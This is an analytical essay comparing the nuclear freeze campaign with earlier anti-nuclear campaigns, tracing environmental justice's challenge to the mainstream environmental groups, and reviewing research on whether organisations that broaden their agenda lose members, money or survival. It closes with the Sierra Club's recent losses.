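| Main source of money | Wealthy Quaker families | Small contributions | Foundations and large donors |

The volunteer figures are rough. Kleidman estimated SANE's by assuming 20 to 40 activists in each chapter, and he gives a lower total elsewhere in the article. Even so, the freeze had perhaps ten times as many volunteers as either predecessor, and a smaller national budget than the Emergency Peace Campaign.

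All three campaigns started fast, had early successes and then declined quickly. This counts against blaming the freeze's decline on broadening, because the earlier campaigns also faded without first taking on more causes. Contributions to SANE dried up after the United States signed a partial test ban treaty in 1963, and the organization shrank. It joined the protests against the Vietnam War only after this decline, which it had survived with a few paid staff and a handful of chapters.

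Kleidman's comparison cannot show that a broader campaign would have lasted longer, since all three of his cases had limited goals and he deliberately left out antiwar movements. It does show a weakness in the separate-campaign design. An organisation built for rapid growth had few means of surviving a defeat. Freeze chapters could join without paying dues or going through a formal process, which made them easy to start. This arrangement also left the national office dependent on foundations and rich individuals, most of whom withdrew after 1984. Many chapters had local roots and carried on.

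### Whether broadening caused the decline

The merger with SANE in 1987 was the freeze campaign's clearest step towards a multi-issue organisation, but it came too late to explain the campaign's decline. Kemper writes that the campaign had exhausted its money and volunteers by the end of 1984, when Reagan won re-election. Large donations fell away soon afterwards. Many supporters then favoured consolidation, and SANE was an established organisation with a well-known name. The merged group took the name Peace Action in 1993.

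Peace groups' language also broadened late. Marullo, in *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, reports surveys of peace organisations in 1988 and 1992, between which the groups moved away from bilateral ideas such as the freeze and towards international cooperation and global interdependence. The movement was already contracting, so decline may have encouraged the broader message, although the message could have made the decline worse. Heaney studied American political parties and news coverage of anti-nuclear protest, and found no apparent advantage for the movement in the shift from arms control to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

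An earlier, informal broadening is harder to dismiss. Kemper argues that "freeze" gradually became a way to express general dissatisfaction with Reagan and Washington, though the official demand had not changed. Then in 1984 the campaign's political committee, Freeze Voter, mobilised thousands of volunteers for the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, and for sympathetic candidates for Congress. The Democratic platform endorsed the freeze. The same proposal that had won in towns that voted for Reagan now carried a strong partisan cue.

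Cortright puts public approval of the freeze at 70% or more as the 1984 election approached, though some observers took Mondale's heavy defeat as a defeat for the freeze too. Activists and donors probably left for some reason other than a collapse in the idea's popularity.

The other explanations fit the dates better, though none fits perfectly. Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that movements against nuclear weapons decline when political institutions appear able to manage the problem, even if they have not solved it. Reagan began to soften his language in April 1982, when he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The New York rally and the referendum victories came afterwards, so conciliatory words alone did not end the protests. By the autumn of 1984 the public had more reason to feel reassured. Reagan had called for better relations in a speech to the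 United Nations, met the Soviet foreign minister and proposed a missile shield to protect against attack.

Compromise in Congress may have had a similar effect. Activists had a victory to point to, but the resolution changed nothing, and politicians were now the freeze's main spokesmen. Kleidman reports that once leading Democrats had embraced the freeze, the national office put more of its money and staff time into national politics and less into local groups. Plans to hire more field organisers suffered partly because the campaign was expanding its Washington offices. This is a kind of dilution unrelated to added causes, because the demand stayed the same while the people who had won the referendums received less help.

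Lost media attention is a weaker explanation. Wittner says that coverage fell rapidly after 1983, and Entman and Rojecki (1993), in *Freezing out the public*, argue that the news media helped keep the public passive even though a stable majority disagreed with government policy. But reporters cover events, and after 1982 the movement staged nothing on the scale of the New York rally. The decline surely caused some of the lost coverage, even if less coverage then made recruiting harder.

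Exhaustion explains the winter of 1984–85 well, since the campaign had spent heavily on an election that it lost. But Meyer thinks that explanations based on fatigue miss how movements interact with government. His objection is reasonable, because volunteers had been working hard for four years, and fatigue alone does not explain why so many stopped when they did.

Cortright, who took part in the movement, disputes that it collapsed. He agrees that the freeze organisation faltered, but 1986 was a high point for membership in SANE and in the Council for a Livable World, another arms-control group. That year the House voted to limit nuclear testing and to cut money for the missile shield. In his account, people had moved to other organisations and tactics. If so, the falling number of freeze chapters would overstate the decline of the disarmament movement as a whole.

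Most plausibly, political setbacks and partial concessions came first, then the movement lost money and volunteers, and then it widened its agenda. Historians cannot easily separate the effects of the early causes, because the House compromise, the arrival of the missiles in Europe and Mondale's defeat all fell within about eighteen months, while Reagan's tone was still softening.

### Whether narrowness made the freeze easy to co-opt

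To co-opt a movement is to adopt its language or part of its demand in a way that weakens it. Reagan did this as early as March 1982, when he told the Oklahoma legislature that a freeze did not go far enough because he wanted to reduce arsenals. The campaign had put disarmament second, so it was badly placed to answer him. The missile shield caused a related difficulty because the freeze proposal did not cover defensive systems and, as Kemper notes, the shield was hard to work into the campaign's simple message. A movement with a fuller view of security might have had a reply ready.

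Democrats also found the freeze convenient. In 1984 the party endorsed it while backing two new missiles, Midgetman and Trident II. Forsberg's original demand for an immediate halt to testing, production and deployment would have ruled out both missiles, as well as the MX. Politicians could support the freeze and the weapons together because Congress had removed the word "immediate" and added 136 lines. The resolution was easy to co-opt because it was vague and non-binding. This weakens the argument against narrowness, since adding more causes would not have fixed either problem and might have given the drafters more demands to make vague.

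The campaigns that followed offer a rough test, since several were narrower than the freeze but aimed at binding decisions about money. SANE and its partners tried to stop the MX missile. Their coalition included the National Taxpayers Union, a machinists' union, ranchers and the Western Shoshone nation, and the Mormon church also opposed the plan to base the missile in Utah and Nevada. By 1985 they had helped cut the programme from 200 missiles to 50. Even this demand was open to bargaining. Some members of Congress offered to support the missile if the White House took arms talks more seriously, but activists rejected the trade.

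Efforts to cut off money for nuclear tests took longer. The House voted for a cut-off in 1986 by 234 to 155, but the Senate did not agree until 1992. President George H. W. Bush opposed the measure but signed it because its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill with $500 million for a particle collider in Texas, his home state. Policy bundling helped here, though the sponsors had to persuade a president and a few legislators rather than the public.

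Historians also disagree about whether co-option was a defeat. Wittner gives the movement and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev much of the credit for the arms reductions that followed. Cortright emphasises that Reagan had moderated his position before Gorbachev took power in 1985. Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit, since it had lost its force before Reagan's second term. Kemper sees an indirect influence, through a climate of opposition that the government had to acknowledge.

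Meyer would judge movements by whether policy moves in their direction, because even the most successful ones get far less than they ask for. The freeze did fairly well by that standard. But policy concessions also made it harder to keep people protesting. A broader movement would have had more demands left to satisfy, so it might have lasted longer without achieving any more on nuclear weapons.

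Local freeze chapters might provide better evidence than the national movement. They were largely free to choose their own work, and some presumably took up Central America or civil disobedience while others kept to the freeze. Reagan's re-election and the House vote affected all of them. Researchers could compare similar chapters from 1982 to 1987 to see whether those with wider agendas lost members faster. They would still have to check whether the agenda widened before the decline began, because a shrinking chapter had reason to look for a new cause.

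## Environmental justice and the mainstream environmental groups

Environmental justice took shape when a civil rights organisation took on an additional cause, whereas the nuclear freeze campaign took shape when its founder dropped one. In 1982 residents of Warren County, North Carolina, a predominantly Black and poor area, tried to stop a landfill for waste containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The Commission for Racial Justice, the civil rights agency of the United Church of Christ, joined their campaign of civil disobedience, and police made more than 500 arrests. The state opened the landfill anyway. Congress's auditors then examined four landfills in the Southeast and found that three of the four nearby communities were majority Black.

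### A cause the conservation groups had declined

The established environmental groups had earlier chances to take up such problems. In 1970 Richard Hatcher, the first Black mayor of Gary, Indiana, told a white middle-class audience of environmentalists that the environmental problems that mattered to Black people were poor sanitation, overcrowding, bad housing and vermin. *The State of Diversity in Environmental Organizations* (Taylor, 2014) reports that in 1972 the Sierra Club asked its members whether it should work on conservation issues that affected "such special groups as the urban poor and ethnic minorities". About 40% strongly opposed the idea and 15% strongly supported it, with younger members more favourable. The phrase "special groups" may have encouraged people to say no, though the margin was wide.

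Many of these members apparently accepted a wider definition of the environment, so long as it did not include poverty and race. In the 1960s the Sierra Club had moved from protecting beautiful places to campaigning on pesticides and pollution, according to an essay in its magazine.

The Commission for Racial Justice thought that communities facing unemployment and bad housing could not make the environment their main concern, so it presented toxic waste as a form of racial discrimination, which it already existed to fight. Civil rights leaders were treating pollution as a civil rights issue years before most conservation groups took up race.

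### The 1987 study

*Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987) presented two national studies that the United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice had begun in January 1986 with a New York research firm. One compared communities that had commercial hazardous waste facilities, which accept other people's waste for a fee, with communities that had none. On average, minorities made up 12% of the population in communities with no facility, 24% in those with one, and 38% in those with two or more facilities or one of the country's five largest landfills.

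Incomes and home values were also lower near the facilities, so the researchers tested several variables together, controlling for region and urbanisation, to see whether poverty explained the association with race. Race was still more strongly associated with the location of facilities than socio-economic status was. The researchers put the odds of finding such a pattern by chance at less than 1 in 10,000.

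The data covered a single point in time, so they could not show whether companies had chosen minority neighbourhoods or whether minority residents had moved in after a facility made housing cheaper. The answer matters more for deciding who is to blame than for deciding who needs protection.

The other study, of closed and abandoned toxic sites, found that three out of five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in a community with at least one such site, as did more than half of all Americans. This racial gap was smaller than the study's usual summary suggests, and much smaller than the gap for commercial facilities.

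The Commission asked for two measures that the federal government eventually adopted. It asked the president for an executive order requiring federal agencies to consider how their policies affected racial and ethnic communities, and it asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set up an office for the same purpose.

### The letters to the Group of Ten

The Group of Ten was an alliance of large environmental organisations, including the Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation and the Environmental Defense Fund. Its leaders first met in January 1981, the day after Reagan's inauguration, because they feared for existing environmental protections, according to EBSCO's *The Group of Ten Meets for the First Time*.

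In January 1990 several civil rights and community groups wrote to mainstream environmental organisations to complain that they hired few minorities and had no connection with the communities that suffered most from pollution. One of the senders, a tenants' group from the Gulf Coast, had first campaigned for housing for the poor. The organisations accepted the hiring figures but denied a racist motive. An Audubon Society manager called its record terrible but could not believe that racism was the cause. Frederic Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund suggested that minorities were drawn to causes such as poverty and discrimination rather than the environment. His explanation treated these causes as separate from environmental ones, a distinction the letter's senders rejected.

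In March the SouthWest Organizing Project (1990), a community group in Albuquerque, sent a longer letter with about a hundred signatures. The signatories accused the large organisations of actively doing harm. The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a national monument on 13,000 acres that the Pueblo of Acoma considered ancestral land. Other conservationists were opposing sheep grazing by a successful Chicano business in one of the poorest parts of the country. The signatories also objected to donations from oil and chemical companies. They gave the organisations 60 days to stop operating in communities of colour, and told them not to resume until leaders from those communities made up 35 to 40% of their staff.

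The critics made separate claims about fairness and strategy, which need different evidence. On fairness, they argued that groups which defined the environment as wilderness and wildlife had left out the people most exposed to pollution. Richard Moore, who directed the SouthWest Organizing Project, told High Country News in 2010 that Earth Day organisers had dismissed contaminated groundwater and uranium mining as irrelevant to their event. He defined the environment as the place where people live, work, play, pray and go to school. The 1987 study supports the fairness claim, at least for hazardous waste.

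Critics argued that the narrow definition was bad strategy because it had lost the movement allies. In the Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists*, David Hahn-Baker, a Black environmentalist who advised the Sierra Club, said the movement would struggle to get the country to recycle 75% of its waste without the millions of Americans who were not white. The land disputes in New Mexico are better evidence, because conservationists there had turned people with a long attachment to the land into opponents. Nobody measured how many allies the movement lost nationally.

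Meeting the staffing target alone would not have satisfied the critics. Leon Guerrero complains in *Letter of intent* that environmentalists misread the letters as a request for a place on their agenda, when the senders were asking them to join a wider struggle for economic and social justice.

### Seventeen principles

In October 1991, about 1,100 people attended the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit in Washington. They adopted 17 principles, which the United Church of Christ has published as *Principles of Environmental Justice* (1991). Some concern pollution in the ordinary sense, such as ending the production of all toxins and hazardous wastes and making polluters pay for the clean-up. The attendees also demanded safe workplaces and compensation for victims, and asked governments to honour treaties with Native peoples. They opposed military occupation, the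 destructive operations of multinational corporations, and experimental medical procedures on people of colour.

The principles defined a common outlook and were not meant as a bill, which could not have covered them all. The groups that shared this outlook mostly worked on something much smaller. The Los Angeles Times had reported the year before that community groups usually had fewer than 100 members and a single issue. In Ponca City, Oklahoma, for example, residents who found orange sludge in their basements camped on the lawn of the state Capitol for three months and sued the oil company Conoco. The company agreed to a $23 million settlement that paid to buy out 400 homes and compensate another 500 families. The movement had a very broad agenda while most of its members ran narrow campaigns against a particular polluter, an arrangement that is favourable under niche theory.

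Michael Fischer, who led the Sierra Club, and John Adams, who led the Natural Resources Defense Council, sat on the summit stage through three hours of criticism and then had three minutes to reply. Fischer promised to make environmental justice integral to the Club. The SouthWest letter had irritated him at first, but he soon saw that he could use it to persuade his own board. One board member had accused him of trying to turn a conservation group into "a social welfare organization".

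### What the established groups changed

Twenty years after the letters, High Country News asked the recipients what they had done. The Sierra Club had hired its first environmental justice organiser in 1992 and now had 12, mostly people of colour, who worked at the invitation of local communities. The Natural Resources Defense Council had added environmental justice to its mission statement. Audubon had opened eight centres in urban neighbourhoods, and a staff committee at the Environmental Defense Fund had sponsored 29 small grants for justice projects since 2004. The National Parks Conservation Association had run a cultural diversity programme from 1996 to 2003. Friends of the Earth thought the letter had been wrong about the group because it already worked on social justice. The article reported the organisations' own accounts without auditing them.

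Staff figures provide a partial check. Taylor collected the earlier figures. The later ones come from Green 2.0, which campaigns for diversity in environmental organisations and also commissioned Taylor's study. Trellis' *Environmental NGOs inch forward racial and ethnic diversity* gives the 2020 figure, and Philanthropy News Digest gives those for 2021 and 2022.

| Year | Organisations counted | People of colour |
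|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 11 national conservation organisations | 16.8% of staff |
| 1990 | Four large groups, in an informal poll | 1.9% of staff |
| 2014 | 191 conservation and preservation organisations | No more than 16% of board or general staff |
| 2020 | Groups reporting to Green 2.0 | 26.3% of staff |
| 2021 | Groups reporting to Green 2.0 | 33.0% of full-time staff |
| 2022 | 64 groups reporting to Green 2.0 | 36.5% of full-time staff |

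The 1990 figure seems incompatible with the 1988 one, probably because the poll counted only professional staff. In 1988, 24 of the 1,317 employees (1.8%) were minority professionals, and the Wilderness Society told the Los Angeles Times in 1990 that 5 of its 130 professionals were from minorities. The samples also differ from year to year, and groups that volunteer data to a diversity campaign may be more diverse than groups that don't.

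Even so, the timing makes it hard to credit the letters with transforming these organisations. In 2014, almost a quarter of a century later, the overall share of people of colour was about the same as in 1988. The increase came afterwards, much of it after 2020, when Green 2.0 was publishing annual results and racial justice had become a national issue for other reasons. In 2023 the share on boards and among senior staff did not grow, according to NAAEE's *2023 NGO and Foundation Transparency Report Card*. Green 2.0 (2024) then reported that the proportion of full-time staff who were people of colour had fallen 9% in a year, the first fall in its series.

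Leadership and partnerships changed less than entry-level hiring. In 2014 none of the conservation organisations with budgets above $1 million had a president from an ethnic minority, and few groups worked with minority or low-income organisations. More than 70% agreed that somebody should create better routes into environmental work for minority and low-income people, but only about half thought they would support such a scheme if it existed. Pearson, in *Green Groups Still Mostly White, Diversity Study Finds*, described a movement that wanted diversity but resisted adding social justice to its missions. If that is right, many groups recruited more widely without expanding their scope.

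Less is known about grants because foundations disclose so little. *Green Funders Still Won't Share Diversity Data, Even Anonymously*, a 2021 article on the Green 2.0 results, reports that only five foundations supplied figures on the people who ran the organisations they funded. People of colour held 34% of board seats and 37% of senior posts at those grantees, but these figures can't be taken to represent the whole field because they come from only five foundations that chose to respond.

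### Whether older work lost resources

Kevin DeLuca, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, raised the dilution objection in comments to High Country News. He argued that society already spends far more on human problems than on wilderness, and that the Sierra Club's spending on cities leaves it less money for wild land in Utah.

The mainstream groups appear to have spent little on environmental justice. Around 2010 the Club's environmental justice programme had a budget of about $1 million a year, a little over 1% of the organisation's 2008 revenue of $87.4 million. The programme's 12 organisers made up about 3% of a staff of more than 350. Its director considered the Club the only large group with a substantial environmental justice staff, so the others presumably spent a smaller share. Fischer had said in 1992 that the struggle for environmental justice "must be the primary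 goal" of the Club's second century. He left the same year, and environmental justice never received anything close to a primary goal's share of the budget. These figures predate the Club's more recent financial and membership troubles.

Conflicts of purpose may have been a bigger problem than spending, though they do not appear in budgets. In September 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council voted to bar the Sierra Club and three other organisations from Hopi land, because their campaign against a power station had deprived the tribe of a buyer for its coal. The president of the Navajo Nation supported the ban, but many leaders of the campaign against coal were Hopi or Navajo. A group that promises to work at a community's request has to decide who speaks for the community, a question that rarely arises when it lobbies for a wilderness bill.

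### Executive orders and their revocation

In February 1994 President Bill Clinton signed Executive Order 12898, which directed federal agencies to identify and address the disproportionate effects of their policies on minority and low-income populations. The Commission for Racial Justice had requested something similar seven years earlier. When Clinton signed the order, the EPA had already created an Office of Environmental Justice.

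An executive order binds agencies only as long as presidents keep it in place. Congress never turned Clinton's environmental justice order into a statute, but it lasted almost 31 years. It survived four later presidencies, including Donald Trump's first term, according to E&E News' *Trump scraps Clinton EJ order, calling it ‘discrimination’*.

Clinton had used an executive order to tell agencies to consider who was harmed. In 2021 President Joe Biden went further with another executive order, which set up the Justice40 initiative. It aimed to direct 40% of the benefits of certain federal programmes to disadvantaged communities. The following year Congress funded block grants for environmental and climate justice, which gave that part of the agenda a basis in legislation.

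Trump revoked the Justice40 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Clinton's order the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Environmental-Justice-Related Executive Orders*. In February the EPA placed 171 employees on leave, and in March its administrator, Lee Zeldin, closed the environmental justice office and the corresponding divisions in all ten regions, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025). In April the agency announced that it was firing 280 people and reassigning 175. By then Zeldin had cancelled a combined total of more than $22 billion in grants and contracts for environmental justice and diversity programmes, according to EPA's *ICYMI* (2025).

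The grants that Congress had funded were somewhat harder to end. In June 2026 a judge ruled that the EPA had unlawfully cancelled the $2.8 billion programme, but did not order the agency to resume it (Dalban, 2026, *Trump’s EPA Unlawfully Cancelled Environmental Justice Grants, Judge Rules*). Representatives of the communities sued again in September (Green, 2026, *Underserved Communities Again Ask Courts to Restore Justice Grant Funding*). The legislation gave them a basis for arguing in court, but they had not yet recovered the money. In August the EPA also moved to drop "disparate impacts", a concept it had used to check that aid reached disadvantaged communities (Bogardus, 2026, *EPA to trim environmental justice rules*).

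Van Deelen (2026), in *Lessons from “Justice40” Can Inform Future Environmental Justice Policy*, notes that the best policies of this kind invest in a place over many years, which is difficult when each administration undoes the last one's work. The modest order and the ambitious one ended in the same week. The modest order lasted three decades and the ambitious one four years mainly because the modest one began earlier, not because it was modest.

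### New constituencies, uncertain results

The wider definition brought new people into environmental politics. *Pollution-Weary Minorities Try Civil Rights Tack* (Suro, 1993) described hundreds of Black, Hispanic, Asian and American Indian groups that had grown into a powerful new movement. The newcomers mostly joined or founded organisations of their own, and Taylor found very few minority members or volunteers in the established groups as late as 2014. The established groups gained partners rather than a new membership, and with those partners they won some victories that would have been difficult alone, such as the 2008 closure of a copper smelter that had released lead and arsenic into El Paso.

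The movement's effect on unequal exposure to pollution is much less clear. High Country News reports that the United Church of Christ's 2007 follow-up to its 1987 study found that the racial disparity around hazardous waste plants had worsened over those 20 years. Executive Order 12898 was in force for most of that period. The disparity might have been worse without it, but the order evidently did not solve the problem.

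Some of the work has outlasted federal support. *Environmental Justice Lives On in Local Communities Despite Federal Rollbacks* (Walker, 2026) describes cities, states and tribal nations that still pursue environmental justice through planning and permitting reforms. A movement of local groups could keep going after losing its office in Washington, much as many freeze chapters did after their national funders left.

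### Partisanship and neutrality

Critics of the wider agenda argue that it turned environmental protection into a partisan cause. AFP's *Trump cuts environment program for low-income, minority communities* (2025) reported that Zeldin defended the closures by telling reporters that "a fortune has been sent to left-wing activist groups". That spring the EPA announced that it was cancelling a $50 million grant to the Climate Justice Alliance, and its press release quoted the group's belief that "climate justice travels through a Free Palestine". The group's statement fit the movement's principles, which had included opposition to military occupation since 1991, but that broad agenda gave an opponent a reason to cut money meant for addressing pollution.

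The quotation was convenient for the EPA, but it probably did not decide the matter, because the agency also cancelled many other grants. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Executive Actions Substantially Revise Environmental Justice Policies and Practices* (2025) places the revocations within a broader effort to remove considerations of race and ethnicity from the federal government. Trump left Clinton's order alone in 2017 but revoked it in 2025, though its text had not changed. By then, diversity programmes had become a major target for Republicans, and Biden had attached far more money to environmental justice. Either change could have made the order a target, and the sequence of events cannot separate their effects. Softer wording did not protect Justice40, which referred only to disadvantaged communities. Trump revoked it before he revoked Clinton's order, which named minority populations.

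Public opinion gives the critics limited support. In *Americans’ Support for Climate Justice*, Carman, Lu and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,011 American adults. Only about a third had heard of climate justice, a related idea that concerns the unequal harms of climate change. After its goals were explained, about half supported them. Predictors of support included party, ideology, race, gender and views about global warming.

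If two-thirds of Americans had never heard the term, the label cannot have driven most of them away. The partisan effect would have had to come from the content of policies, or from politicians and donors who knew the term. Support from half is also a weak base for a policy that has to survive changes of government. But the parties were already divided over global warming, so the link with party does not show that justice aims added to the division. Experiments that add such aims to a climate proposal are a better test.

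Defenders of environmental justice reply that the older environmental movement was never neutral about whom it protected. In *Unequal Protection*, Lavelle and Coyle (1992) examined every federal environmental lawsuit concluded over seven years, along with the government's clean-up of hazardous sites, and found that the government favoured white communities over minority ones. If so, a policy that ignores race may continue that pattern, and a movement that calls such a policy neutral is unknowingly taking a side.

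The reply is persuasive about fairness, but it does not address the critics' point about votes. Most voters can think enforcement is neutral even when it is unequal, so a movement that draws attention to the inequality may be correct and still lose support. Staying silent about waste sites may help a conservation group keep a few conservative donors, but it harms the people who live beside the sites.

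## Membership, money and survival in organisations that widened their agenda

The established environmental groups spent too little on environmental justice for their accounts to show what it costs an organisation to widen its agenda substantially. Sociologists have approached the question by following many organisations over time to see which closed. Their results conflict, partly because they used different sources to identify the organisations.

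### Which organisations close

Olzak and Johnson tested niche theory on environmental organisations and found that groups spanning several distant issues were significantly more likely to disband than specialised ones. ("Significantly" means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, which could still be small.) Breadth here depends on the distance between issues as well as their number, so a group that works on rivers and wetlands is less broad than one that works on rivers and prison reform. Larger and more complex organisations had economies of scale, while young groups were more likely to disband.

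King and Soule (2008), in *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, came close to the opposite result. They studied protest organisations in the peace, women's and environmental movements and found that specialising in particular goals or tactics generally made a group less likely to survive. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, they drew their sample from New York Times reports of protests between 1960 and 1986, keeping the groups that were active in New York State.

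Specialists did better in movements that a few organisations dominated. King and Soule measured this concentration with the Herfindahl index, which economists use for markets. It is the sum of the squares of each organisation's share of the total. Ten organisations of equal size give an index of 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. If one organisation has 70% and three others have 10% each, the index is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52.

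The reasoning behind this exception comes partly from research on American breweries. Big brewers competed for the average drinker, and microbreweries opened to serve people with other tastes. Similarly, a group devoted to one river may find supporters whom the giant environmental organisations neglect. A movement made up of many medium-sized groups may leave fewer such gaps. A specialist in that movement has no other issue to attract support if interest in its own fades.

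The method could also explain some of the disagreement. A group that made the newspaper only once would have few recorded goals and a short recorded life, so it might look like a specialist that soon disbanded. Groups that lobbied or sued without protesting would not appear at all. King and Soule also found that competition pushed groups to specialise, so some of their specialists may already have been in difficulty. The question is not settled, but Olzak and Johnson's result seems the better guide for an environmental organisation, since their study focused on such groups and accounted for how far apart the issues were.

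The findings on revenue differ from those on survival. Mayer and Fischer (2023), in *Exploring Niche Alteration in Nonprofit Organizations*, tracked changes in the codes that classify American nonprofits by purpose and found that total revenue tended to rise in organisations that changed their niche. Organisations were more likely to change if they were younger, larger or relied on fewer sources of income.

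This is some evidence that leaving a familiar niche does not have to ruin an organisation, but it is weak evidence about broadening, because a food bank that becomes a housing charity has changed its niche without widening it. Mayer and Fischer also expected nonprofits to move towards available money. A director who has already found a willing funder may change the organisation's purpose and then report higher revenue. Directors who add a cause out of conviction may have no such funder, so their revenue may not rise.

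### What specialists achieve

An organisation can survive for decades without accomplishing much, so several researchers have studied results instead. In *Claim Specialization, Tactical Diversity and the Protest Environment*, Piazza and Wang (2020) examined protests against planned nuclear power units in the United States between 1960 and 1995. Protests were more likely to succeed when they tailored their claims to the target and varied their tactics. A tailored claim might be that a particular reactor would stand near an earthquake fault, rather than that nuclear power is bad in general. How much tailoring helped depended on whether other protesters nearby were making different claims.

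Specialists also seem better at drawing attention to a problem. *The Power of Specialization* (Shibaike, 2023) compared conservation issues involving different mammals from 2008 to 2015. Public attention to an issue was strongly associated with the number of specialist groups working on it, while the priorities of leading generalists, such as the World Wildlife Fund, explained little. The generalists reached a wider but less attentive audience.

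Animals that are already popular probably attract specialist groups, so the association alone does not show that the groups created the interest. In Shibaike's history of the pangolin, a scaly mammal, however, specialist groups began raising awareness and generalist groups later joined their campaign. In that case, at least, each kind of group did something the other was less suited to.

A movement may benefit from variety even if its member organisations do not. In *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, Olzak and Ryo found that a wider range of goals among Black civil rights organisations increased the rate of protest, while a wider range of tactics increased the chance of getting the policy the movement wanted. Protest and resources also increased the variety of goals and tactics, so it is hard to say how much of the effect ran in each direction.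 But the findings are compatible with a movement made up of specialist organisations.

Faupel (2010), in *The pitfalls of winning*, compared two organisations from the first wave of feminism and found that single-issue groups reacted faster and more sharply to outside events than multi-issue ones. This helps during a crisis but makes it difficult to keep people mobilised for long. SANE similarly lost contributions after the partial test ban treaty of 1963. Two organisations are weak evidence for a general rule, but the mechanism is plausible because a victory removes the reason to belong.

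Coalitions avoid some of these trade-offs but may create another. Gillian Murphy (2005) found that, among transnational environmental organisations, growth in the number of coalitions made people less likely to found new organisations. If new organisations tend to be specialists, a movement that relies heavily on coalitions could end up with fewer of the groups that are best at drawing attention.

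### The Sierra Club adds causes

The Sierra Club, which had only a small environmental justice programme around 2010, is the best-documented recent case of an organisation broadening its agenda. In *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*, a New York Times investigation, Fahrenthold and Brown (2025) reported that the Club had lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019, had held three rounds of layoffs since 2022, and faced a projected deficit of $40 million. It gave $3.6 million in federal political donations during the 2020 campaign and nothing in 2024.

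The Sierra Club began widening its agenda when it was rich from donations that poured in during Donald Trump's first term. Its leaders took up racial justice, labour rights, gay rights and immigrant rights. In 2017 Michael Brune, then the executive director, told members that they could not defend the environment from inside a box labelled "environmental issues". This was an argument about the nature of the problem and also about recruiting, much like the one that environmental justice groups had made to the Club in 1990.

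The clearest sign of a shift in effort is the Sierra Club's 2019 budget, which assigned the equivalent of 108 full-time employees to a "national equity investment". Jim Dougherty, a Club director, objected that the equivalent of only two full-time employees were working to protect the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge from Trump. He said no other board member agreed with him, and the budget passed. Legal Planet's *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?*, a post by the law professor Jonathan Zasloff, quotes the Times investigation that reported this.

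Dougherty's comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the refuge was one campaign among many and the Club had hundreds of employees. A fair comparison would include everyone who worked on the environment. Most of the 108 full-time equivalents also came from redirecting part of existing employees' time rather than from new hires, so the figure could mean 432 people spending a quarter of their week on equity. That costs little extra money, but it still dilutes the Club's focus and affects more people than a separate department would.

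Some organisations added issues that were closer to their earlier work than they seemed. In June 2022 the Sierra Club (2022) announced that its board had endorsed "comprehensive, voluntary reproductive health care for all". This policy replaced an older one focused on population, so the Club had a position on a related subject long before it turned to social justice. The board, which had just gained five new members, is elected by the Club's members, so the policy was not simply imposed by staff. However, the members who vote may differ from those who only pay dues.

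The Club had worked on wilderness, pesticides and pollution before most people had heard of climate change, so the Times description of it as having given up a "singular focus on climate change" is misleading. A current member who replied to Zasloff's post complained of colleagues who want the Club to work only on cutting greenhouse gases. For that member, a climate-only agenda would also be a break with tradition. The Club expanded from a wide range of environmental issues to a wide range of progressive causes, and Olzak and Johnson associate that kind of distance between issues with organisations closing.

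### How much the Club lost

The 60% figure mostly measures casual supporters. In August 2025 the Club counted 1.5 million "champions", its term for a loose category of backers, about 60% below the 2019 peak. Dues-paying membership had fallen by 27% since the start of 2021, which is a serious loss but less than half as large, even allowing for the different starting dates.

The definition of a supporter was also flexible. In January 2023, Gelles (2023) wrote in the same newspaper that the Club had "more than a million members and supporters". That description is consistent with four million supporters in 2019 and about 1.5 million in 2025, but also with many other figures. The Club told the Times that in 2023 it had reduced its efforts to recruit casual supporters. Most of the decline had already happened by then, so this decision explains only the later part.

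Revenue fell much less than the number of supporters. The Club raised $173 million in fiscal 2023. Its 2024 filing showed $169.0 million in revenue and $171.8 million in expenses, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research centre. The shortfall of $2.8 million was under 2% of spending. The $40 million shortfall was a projection, and managers could cut costs to avoid it.

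Adjusted for inflation, the Club's revenue in 2024 was still roughly a third above the $87.4 million that High Country News reported for 2008, if the two figures cover the same parts of the organisation. Its finances had worsened from an unusually high point, but its income had not fallen back to its level before the expansion.

The Club later cut spending. The Progressive Workers Union (2025), which represents Club staff, reported that the board approved a $144 million budget for fiscal 2025–26. That is about 16% below the expenses in the 2024 filing. The board voted 10 to 5 for the budget, which the union and volunteer leaders opposed. The Club then announced about 30 layoffs, its second round that year.

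### Fading donations and rising costs

Some of the supporters gained under Trump would probably have left after his term anyway. People who donate in anger at a president have less reason to donate once he is out of office, and the fall in dues-paying members covers the years after Joe Biden replaced him. Casual supporters also left at a higher rate than long-standing members. If the new causes had driven people away, the losses should have been greatest among long-standing members, who had joined for the old causes. This is only weak evidence for the Trump explanation, because casual supporters are always easier to lose.

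Trump does not fully explain the Sierra Club's loss of supporters, because they did not come back when he won again in 2024. The number of champions fell in the month after the election, and Loren Blackford, who became executive director in 2025, told the Times that the Club had no direct "Trump bump" like the first one.

The wider agenda is only one of several possible reasons. The Club had recently scaled back its recruitment of casual supporters, so it was less able to sign them up when a new surge came. Its internal troubles may have discouraged donors. The staff union pointed to greater competition for donations, which would have affected other environmental organisations too.

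Costs explain more of the deficit. An internal document projected that labour costs would double between 2016 and 2024 because of higher salaries, more expensive health care and more hiring. An organisation that spends 60% of its budget on staff needs 60% more revenue to break even if its labour costs double. A conservation group that took positions only on forests would have the same problem if it used temporary donations to hire permanent staff.

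Zasloff relays the Times' report that Ben Jealous, executive director from 2023, paid senior staff more than $300,000. Laid-off employees could reasonably resent such salaries, but there were too few senior staff for their pay to account for much of the increase.

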